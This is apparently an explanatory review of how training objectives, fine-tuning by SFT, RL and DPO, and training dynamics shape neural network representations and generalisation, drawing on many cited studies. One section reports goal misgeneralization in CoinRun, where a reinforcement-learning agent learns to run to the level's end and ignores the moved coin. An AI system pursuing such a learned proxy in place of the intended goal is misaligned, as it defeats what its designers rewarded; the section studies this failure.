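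It is safer to test every layer, and compare the whole curves of scores as well as the best ones, than to compare two objectives at the same layer number. The same processing can happen at different depths, as it seemed to in Shekhar and colleagues' networks. If the experimenter uses the test data to choose the best of 50 layers, its score will look a little too good. Mehta and Bonner avoided this by using separate images.

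## Fine-tuning by imitation and by reward

The experiments so far mostly compare pretraining objectives. For most current language models, the objective changes after pretraining. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers, and then often use reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good answers of its own.

SFT needs questions $x$ with answers $y$ from some source $q$, such as people or another model. With $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, the loss is

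$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim q}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so SFT is next-token prediction on the answers.

RL needs a reward $r(x,y)$, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It maximises the average reward of answers that the model itself produces:

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

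In practice, the training procedure samples some answers from the model, treats them as fixed, and takes a step to reduce

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The advantage $A$ compares an answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question. Answers that earned higher rewards than the others become more likely, and the rest become less likely.

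### Two changes at once

The SFT loss uses outside answers and gives each a weight of 1, while the RL loss uses the model's own answers and can give them negative weights. Replacing SFT with RL therefore changes both the text the model learns from and how each answer is weighted. If the resulting models differ, the cause could be the reward, the use of wrong answers, or training on text to which the model already assigned high probability.

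The definition of an objective doesn't determine which of these counts as data. An answer is both the target of the loss and part of the input, because the model predicts each word piece from the earlier ones.

Researchers also use "reinforcement learning" (RL) to mean different things. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses fixed pairs of answers to train a model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. Many researchers count DPO as RL, even though the model doesn't have to produce any answers during training.

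### Following a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can apply what they have learned when the rules change, measuring only behaviour. In the first task, a card game, the model has to combine four card values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt includes these values. In the second task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with commands such as "north" and has to use "left" and "right" in the test.

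Chu and colleagues started all the models from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already received some SFT on the task. They then continued training with either SFT or RL, using the same estimated amount of computation for each. They also tested the models on changes in appearance, such as red cards after training on black ones.

| Test | Start (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
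|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new rule | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards as images, new rule | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Streets as text, new commands (single steps) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Streets as images, new commands (single steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Streets as images, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised every score, and SFT lowered every one. The test in new cities has only 18 routes. The model completed 3 of them at the start, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL, so SFT's decline there is a single route, while RL's gain is 11. The most striking result is SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3%, but there the model lost an ability to use the new commands that it had from the start, which isn't quite the same as failing to gain one.

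The training conditions also favoured RL. In the test, all the models could revise a failed answer after feedback from an automatic checker. The RL models had also been trained this way, while the SFT models had learned only from single correct answers. Chu and colleagues therefore repeated SFT on the text card game with examples that included errors and feedback. Performance on the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself and not its data, though one alternative dataset is thin support for such a general claim. The chance to revise clearly mattered to RL, because its gain on the new card rule was 0.48 points with one attempt per problem and 5.99 points with ten.

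RL also made the models better at recognising the cards in a picture, while SFT made them worse. The reward included a penalty for misreading the cards, so RL trained recognition directly. The SFT answers listed the cards too, but Chu and colleagues suspect that the reasoning dominated the loss because it contained far more words.

RL still needed SFT first. Without it, every RL run on the text card game failed because the model's rambling answers contained nothing the checker could reward. RL also couldn't fix a model that had already overfitted to the training rule.

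### Better examples for imitation

Several later studies got much better generalisation from SFT by changing its data. The 2025 paper *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* disputes Chu and colleagues' conclusion, reporting that ordinary SFT can match or beat RL with suitable examples. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount and source of the data for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. SFT improved greatly when it had as many examples as RL had correct answers to learn from. When it had as many as the total number of answers sampled during RL, it generalised as well as RL, and mixing answers from different sources made it generalise better than RL.

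*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL has an advantage for models that handle images, but proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities instead of whether it gains new ones.

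*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists studies for and against SFT, including some in which SFT before RL helped weak models and harmed strong ones. But if changing only the examples can remove RL's advantage, what Chu and colleagues found can't be true of the SFT loss in general.

### How far a model moves from where it started

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared more carefully how well models retain old abilities after SFT and RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They measured the language models' old abilities with six tests unrelated to the training tasks, such as MMLU. For SFT on mathematics and chemistry, the example answers came from larger models. For RL on the language tasks, they used GRPO, which samples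 a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old tests. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new task but caused much more forgetting, especially after training on mathematics. SFT showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

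The best predictor of forgetting that they found was the KL divergence between the original model $p_0$ and the fine-tuned one, averaged over questions from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y p_0(y \mid x)\log\frac{p_0(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and large when the fine-tuned model rarely gives answers that the original model gave often.

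Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which differ only in wording, and one wrong answer, C. The original model is right 80% of the time, and two fine-tuned models are each right 96% of the time.

| Model | A | B | C | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Keeps its preference for A | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Switches to B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 1.64 |

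For the first fine-tuned model, the calculation with natural logarithms is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.72} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.24} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.04} \approx 0.18.$$

The second model has moved about nine times as far as the first but is no more accurate. SFT could easily produce the second model if all the example answers used wording B. A reward for correctness does not favor switching to B, because both wordings receive the same reward and the model samples A three times as often.

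Shenfeld and colleagues support this with a proof. Sampling answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones yields the distribution closest to the model's own among those that are always correct. Under further assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest solution that the model can represent. The proof measures closeness with the divergence reversed, swapping $p_0$ and $p_\theta$, and they acknowledge that real networks don't generally satisfy its assumptions.

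To test the prediction, they took a three-layer network that had learned to recognise digits and clothes, trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured what it forgot about clothes. Naming any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so there were many equally accurate solutions. Across about 500 saved networks per method, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on how their size was measured, and changes in activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL explained 71%. The reversed KL did almost as well in the small network, at 93%, so the evidence that staying close to the original outputs matters is stronger than the evidence for this exact measure.

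### Separating the model's own answers from the reward

To find out which part of RL prevents forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Model's own answers | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Correct and incorrect answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and raises the probability of the correct ones. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, with the reward used only to select them. SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside the model.

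1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which trained on the model's own answers, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a smaller KL divergence and less forgetting. Training on incorrect answers as negative examples made little difference. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who also found that RL causes less forgetting but attributed it to the negative examples.

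This is the best available test of the confound, although it covers a single task and SimPO differs from GRPO in its formula as well as in the answers it trains on. Two experiments with the small network support the same conclusion. In the first, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs and used them for SFT. The network forgot less than with RL. In the second, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of an RL-trained network, and it matched that network on both the new and old tasks.

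Imitation can therefore preserve old abilities as well as RL does, if the model is given the right answers to imitate. RL's advantage in these experiments comes mostly from which answers the model trains on. The model doesn't need to produce those answers itself, as long as they are close to what it would have produced.

### What happens to the representations

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the original and fine-tuned language models represent random paragraphs from Wikipedia. They used a variant of centered kernel alignment that counts only pairs of texts that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, although the two fine-tuned models had similar accuracy on the new task.

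RL disturbed the internal arrangement of unrelated text much less than SFT did. But SFT used outside answers, so this comparison has the same confound as the behavioural one. A score for 1–0 Reinforce would show whether the model's own answers also protect its representations. In the small network, how much activations changed was a fairly poor guide to what the network forgot, which is a reason for caution about linking the two results.

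### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of published models before and after fine-tuning. It counts a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL, which in this paper includes DPO, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

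The few weights that changed were spread over nearly all the layers, so the training may have affected how much of the model works. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and let only those weights change, they got nearly the same model, with slightly better average test scores.

They also found that the source of the answers mattered more than the loss. The table gives the percentage of weights that stayed the same.

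| Loss | Answers unlike the model's own (%) | Answers close to the model's own (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.8 | 69.4 and 91.2 |
| DPO | 6.8 and 7.7 | 81.4 |

For SFT, the close answers were correct ones the model had produced. Before DPO, the model had gone through SFT on the same data. The models in the table differ in other ways, but the pattern matches what Shenfeld and colleagues found for forgetting.

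The percentages depend heavily on how the computer stores numbers. These models use bfloat16, a compact format with few digits of precision. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000003 to a weight of 0.01 leaves it unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated RL with a more precise format, the model performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged.

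*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) combines the two findings. RL becomes unstable with large steps, so researchers use small ones, and bfloat16 rounds away many of the resulting weight changes. Even so, RL leaves more weights unchanged than SFT does in models stored in bfloat16. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a method designed for bfloat16 and found 36% to 92% after RL, against typically 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. But these weights may be unchanged only because the steps were small, not because RL found a special set of weights to adjust.

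### Training the eyes of a vision-language model

Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, measured both behaviour and representations. (MLLMs are language models that also take images.) They connected image encoders to Qwen2.5 language models, trained the combination on questions about images, and finished with either SFT or DPO on the same 20,000 images and questions. SFT used the preferred answer $y^+$. DPO used the rejected answer $y^-$ as well, with the loss

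$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the image and question, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to differences, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

After training, Song and colleagues detached the image encoder and tested it without the language model. They used a linear probe to predict ImageNet categories and a small nonlinear probe to label the regions of a scene. They repeated these measurements for GRPO with a different model.

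| Comparison | ImageNet probe, SFT → RL (%) | Scene regions, SFT → RL (%) | Questions about images, SFT → RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B with a SigLIP2 encoder | 48.5 → 50.5 | 30.2 → 30.9 | 59.4 → 61.0 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.0 → 53.9 | 33.7 → 35.5 | 62.8 → 65.9 |

The differences are modest but consistent. DPO outperformed SFT on scene regions with all six encoders that Song and colleagues tried. It helped most with questions that depend on reading text or inspecting details, and hardly at all with questions about general knowledge. When the team froze the encoders and connected them to a new language model, those trained with DPO still scored about a point higher than those trained with SFT.

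The GRPO comparison has the usual confound, because GRPO trains on the model's own answers. The DPO comparison avoids this by using fixed answers for both methods, but DPO receives two answers per question and SFT only one. Song and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest extending SFT to include negative examples. DPO's lead on questions about images also depended on the data, shrinking from 1.9 points to 1.2 and 0.8 on two sets of examples chosen to suit SFT better.

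The rejected answer may be what helps the encoder. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, both answers begin by confirming that the window has curtains, but one describes a floral pattern and the other calls them white. The shared opening has the same probability in both answers, so it cancels out of the DPO loss. The loss then depends on the words that differ, and the model needs visual information about the curtains to choose between them. SFT spreads its loss over all the words, including many that the model could predict without the picture. Song and colleagues found that DPO's training signal concentrated on the relevant parts of the image, while SFT's was more scattered.

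Negative examples thus seem to help an encoder capture visual detail, even though they did little to prevent forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment. The two results are compatible because a loss can train a model to represent more detail without keeping its answers close to the original ones.

The size of the language model, however, affected the encoder more than the choice of loss did. Under DPO, training the encoder with a 7-billion-parameter language model instead of a 0.5-billion-parameter one raised its ImageNet score by 4.4 points, roughly twice the gain from replacing SFT with DPO.

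## Same objective, different internal representations

The SFT and RL models that Shenfeld and colleagues compared were trained on different objectives and differed internally. Networks trained on the same objective can also differ internally, because a loss usually depends only on the outputs, and many sets of weights produce the same outputs.

### Two networks that copy their input

A network with two layers and no nonlinear steps is enough to show the problem. The first layer turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $h = W_1x$, and the second turns these into the output $W_2h$. Suppose the network has to copy its input, with the loss

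$$L = \lVert W_2W_1x - x \rVert^2.$$

The loss is zero for every input if $W_2W_1$ equals the identity matrix $I$, which leaves a vector unchanged. The simplest solution is $W_1 = W_2 = I$. Another is

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer of this second network multiplies one coordinate by 10 and divides the other by 10, and the next layer reverses both changes. The table gives the distances between the hidden activations for three inputs.

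| Pair of inputs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10.00 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 10.00 |

In the first network, the three inputs are at similar distances from one another. In the second, (1, 0) and (1, 1) are both about 100 times as far from (0, 1) as they are from each other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gives the two networks a score of only 0.5, although they produce identical outputs for every possible input. The loss is zero for both networks, so further training on it would change neither.

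A penalty on large weights rules out the second network. The squared weights add up to 4 in the first network and 200.02 in the second. If one layer multiplies a coordinate by $a$ and the next divides it by $a$, the penalty for that coordinate is $a^2 + 1/a^2$, which is smallest when $a$ is 1 or −1. Among networks that copy perfectly, minimizing the penalty determines the distances between hidden activations but not the activations themselves, because rotating them and then rotating them back leaves the penalty unchanged.

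Adding this penalty to the loss makes it part of the objective. Many training recipes instead build it into the optimiser as weight decay, which can change the representation without changing the objective or what the network computes.

### When function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every solution for two-layer linear networks with a wide enough hidden layer. For any training data, they describe all the pairs of weight matrices that reach the lowest possible squared error. Given one such pair, any reversible matrix $Q$ yields another:

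$$W_1 \to QW_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2Q^{-1}.$$

There is still more freedom if some directions in the input don't matter for the task or never occur in the training data.

Braun and colleagues showed how much freedom this allows with a task in which a network receives a random code for each item and must output the item's place in a hierarchy. They found a solution in which the items' hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, but its hidden layer no longer reflects the hierarchy. They call such representations task-agnostic.

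Other solutions have task-specific representations, meaning that the training data fully determine how similar any two items are in the hidden layer. This is true of the solutions that minimise the combined size of the hidden activations and the output weights, where items closer in the hierarchy have more similar representations. It is also true of the solutions with the smallest total weights, where the similarities reflect the random input codes as well.

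Two networks can also share a hidden layer but compute different functions, because their output weights can differ. This is compatible with the conclusion of Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, that similar representations guarantee similar function. They define function by what a suitable output layer could extract from a representation, while Braun and colleagues mean what the network actually outputs. By Almudévar and Ortega's broadest definition, even the two copying networks have the same representation, because each hidden layer contains all the information about the input. Their representations count as different only when the comparison allows a limited set of transformations, such as rotation and uniform scaling.

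The type of solution a network learns can mislead researchers who compare networks. Braun and colleagues changed networks' weights while preserving each network's function and type of solution. When they predicted one network's activations from another's with a linear map, the accuracy depended mainly on the types of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks had a task-agnostic representation. Brain-Score, which Xie and colleagues used to compare networks with the visual cortex, relies on similar linear predictions.

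### Why noise in the weights matters

Braun and colleagues asked what advantage a task-specific representation might offer, since it doesn't improve a network's outputs. The advantage can't be better accuracy on new inputs or less sensitivity to input noise, because two networks that compute the same function give the same output for every input.

Noise in the weights does distinguish them. If every weight in a linear network receives a small independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error for an input rises by approximately

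$$\sigma^2\left(n\lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2\,\lVert x\rVert^2\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs. The first term is large if the hidden activations are large, because they multiply the errors in the output weights. The second is large if the output weights are large, because they multiply the errors from the first layer. Averaged over the three inputs in the table, the increase is $5.3\sigma^2$ for the first copying network and $267\sigma^2$ for the second, or about 50 times as much.

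A network can't avoid this just by making its hidden activations small, because its output weights then have to be large. Braun and colleagues proved that the most robust networks, which balance the two, have only task-specific representations. They suggest that pressure for robust weights could help explain why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often have similar representations.

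Their proofs cover linear networks, but they found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that recognises handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image. They also altered networks in ways that preserve the function exactly, such as adding hidden units with no effect on the output, or scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weights down. These altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when they added noise to the weights.

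However, researchers had to construct the elephants deliberately. Ordinary training from small starting weights had given the digit network a task-specific representation. The proofs show which solutions exist, but not which ones training is likely to find.

### Language models with equal loss and unequal transfer

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences in trained language models. They generated text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss on masked words. They then trained models to near this limit and tested how well the models' representations transferred to other tasks.

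One dataset came from a random grammar that builds sentences as trees. The later tasks were to identify the grammar's hidden symbols at particular places in the tree. The table compares linear-probe accuracies for two transformers with the same architecture and 235 million parameters, and for a "look-up table" that uses the correct word probabilities as its representation.

| Model | Masked-word loss | Task A (%) | Task B (%) |
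|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to harm transfer | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The look-up table has the lowest possible loss and the lowest scores, so the ordinary model's higher scores can't be due to a lower loss. A transformer could in principle implement this table, but ordinary training led to a different solution. The grammar was easier to extract from that solution's hidden layers than from the correct probabilities.

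The second model is a less direct test of whether one objective can produce different representations, because Liu and colleagues gave it an extra objective that rewarded poor transfer. They also found differences without the extra objective. When they continued ordinary training after the loss had levelled off, accuracy on later tasks kept improving. Larger models also did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of artificial text. Longer training is the cleaner comparison, because a larger model has a different architecture.

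The models that transferred better also had flatter solutions, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model trained to transfer badly.

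Flatness is closely related to the robustness that Braun and colleagues studied. For a model at its lowest loss, small independent errors in the weights raise the expected loss by approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta + \epsilon)] - L(\theta) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2L(\theta)\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ stands for the errors and $\mathrm{Tr}(\nabla^2L)$ is the trace. A model with a smaller trace is therefore more robust to noise in its weights.

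Training can produce this kind of noise. A language model trains on small random batches of text, and even a perfect model can't predict every word, so each batch still changes the weights slightly. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, these changes gradually move a model towards flatter solutions with the same loss. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, but the experiments used AdamW, a more complex optimiser.

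A simpler proof suggests why a flatter solution might transfer better. In a language made only of matching brackets, a small transformer can recover a hidden bracket by counting left and right brackets, or by combining many random features that happen to give the right answer. The counting solution is flatter, and it helps with a new task, measuring how unbalanced a string is. It isn't clear how far this extends to natural language. Liu and colleagues note that training models to the lowest possible loss on real text is currently too expensive, so their equal-loss comparisons use only simplified data.

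### Two ways to draw the same skull

Differences between hidden layers are easier to see in networks that each draw a single picture. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting one hidden unit's activations the same way shows what that unit contributes.

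One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Users chose the pictures they liked from a set of 15, and the site made new ones by randomly changing the weights and connections of the networks behind the chosen ones. Over many generations, this process produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form without altering its calculations. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull image's colours.

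The finished pictures look the same, but the hidden layers are very different. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and continues through the layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and many of the hidden patterns look little like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights controlled meaningful features, such as the height of the mouth, and one made the skull appear to wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and usually broke its symmetry. The team found similar contrasts for images of a butterfly and an apple. The disorder remained when they looked along different directions in the hidden layers, so the trained network's representation probably isn't just a rotated version of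 the Picbreeder network's.

This comparison doesn't hold the objective fixed, however. Picbreeder had no target image, and its users could change direction whenever something interesting appeared. Its networks also started small and grew, and symmetry emerged in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. The trained network had its full size and final target from the start. Any of these differences could have affected the representation.

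Kumar and colleagues cite one earlier experiment that separates some of the possible causes. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular images as fixed targets, without people guiding the search, the resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target is a cause, though a larger network isn't necessarily disorganised.

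Each training step also computed the loss on all the pixels at once, so training lacked the random variation between batches that Liu and colleagues think leads to flatter solutions. Training another skull network on small random batches, or with a penalty on large weights, would show whether the disorder comes from having a fixed target or from this way of training on it.

The paper argues more broadly that large language models may have similarly disorganised representations, which could limit how well they generalise. Much of the evidence comes from inconsistent answers. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed each time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The inconsistency could come from separate internal procedures for pencils and chickens, but confirming this would require looking inside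 the models.

### Which of two equally useful clues does a network learn?

Training data can also leave open which rule a network should learn. If every triangle in the training images is red and every trapezium is orange, a network can label the images by shape or by colour with the same loss. Hermann and Lampinen (2020) created this situation in *What shapes feature representations?*, using computer-drawn images that varied in shape, colour and texture. They trained two kinds of image network and used linear probes to test which features the upper layers represented.

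When shape and colour predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more clearly than shape. When shape and texture were equally predictive, the networks represented shape more clearly. The less clearly represented feature was sometimes harder to extract after training than before, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

The preference matched how easily each feature could be decoded before training. In the upper layers of networks with random weights, colour was already the easiest to decode linearly, followed by shape and then texture. The objective rewarded both features equally, so the architecture and starting weights probably helped determine which one the network used.

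In another experiment, a network relied more on an easy feature than on a harder one that predicted the labels better. The network received 32 binary digits. Half of the digits contained a feature that a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained one that required a nonlinear calculation. The easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, and the harder one matched it 90% of the time. Using the harder feature would have allowed higher accuracy, so the objective alone can't explain the result. The experiment used only 256 training examples, and more data might have changed the outcome.

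The objective still had a large effect on representations. Networks trained to recognise the same feature were more alike than networks trained to recognise different ones. But how much the representations varied between runs depended on the task. Two networks trained on shape had an RSA similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.41 for two trained on texture, the harder task.

### An agent that ran past the coin

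When two clues always occur together in training, which one a network relies on may have no visible effect until they occur separately. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game where an agent must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent started at the left of each level and received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained the agent with reinforcement learning on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right.

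In those levels, rewarding the agent for reaching the right-hand end would have been practically the same as rewarding it for reaching the coin. The agent learned to reach the end reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting collected coins can hide this failure, because an agent may run into a coin by accident. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests the small difference may come from better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than if the coin had been invisible, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

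Different parts of the agent even learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor, which chose the agent's moves, learned to move right, while the critic, which estimated future reward, associated reward with the wall at the end of the level. Both used the same image-processing layers. The critic gave its highest estimates near the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

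These tests don't show whether the shared layers represented the coin. Hermann and Lampinen found that networks often retain some information about features they don't use, so a linear probe might have detected the coin even though the critic didn't use it.

A related maze experiment points to the same preference for colour that Hermann and Lampinen found. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding mazes where the red line was in the way, the agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time.

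In two CoinRun studies, changing only the training levels changed what the agent pursued, even though the reward still came from reaching the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin in new places, and more random placement increased that likelihood further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin could appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. That was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the test levels.

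## Comparing many trained models at once

Controlled experiments usually compare only a few networks, so they can't settle how much the objective matters in general. Some researchers therefore survey dozens of models that other people have already trained. These surveys cover a far wider variety of models than one team could afford to train, but the models usually differ in objective, data and architecture at once.

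### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the boldest claim to come out of such a survey. It proposes that neural networks with different objectives, data and kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Photographs and text both record events in the world, so a network that models either record well enough should also model the events behind it. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

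To measure agreement between two models, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours. For each item $i$ in a test set of $n$ items, they found the $k$ other items with the most similar representations in model A, $N_A(i)$, and did the same for model B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

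When a vision model is compared with a language model, each item is a photograph for the first and its caption for the second. Huh and colleagues chose this measure after centered kernel alignment (CKA) showed only a very weak trend. CKA counts every pair of items, but they argue that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

One study compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places, measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbours any two models shared. It also tested the models with linear probes on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks agreed more with one another than weak models did. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained with a contrastive objective, and these differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. The differences in performance therefore probably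 reflect the training images more than the objective.

The comparison between vision and language used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text had internal representations more similar to those of vision models. Among the vision models, CLIP, which learns from captions, was the most similar to the language models, but it became less similar after fine-tuning on ImageNet categories. That drop suggests that the objective matters, although fine-tuning also introduced new images.

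The highest agreement between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence, and the objective has a different role in each. One cause is the number of tasks a model has to solve, which the objective directly affects. Every training example and every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations work for a model that must do many things. They argue that contrastive learning, reconstructing hidden patches and next-token prediction each amount to many tasks at once, and may constrain a network more than classifying ImageNet photographs does.

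Another proposed cause is size, because a larger network can get closer to the best representation for its objective. But two large networks with different objectives will converge only if those objectives have similar best solutions. The remaining proposed cause is that deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly. This could explain why networks rarely develop needlessly complicated internal layouts like the elephants of Braun and colleagues. The tendency can come from training itself or from added penalties such as weight decay, and depends little on what the network must predict.

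Their mathematical argument also depends on the objective. It concerns a contrastive learner that has to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the lowest loss requires

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $f$ gives the representation, $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability of the two observations occurring close together, and $c$ is a constant. Suppose each of two events makes up 10% of observations, and the probability of the pair is 5%. The logarithm is then $\ln(0.05/0.01) \approx 1.6$. If every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and text. A vision network and a language network would both arrive at 1.6, apart from the constant.

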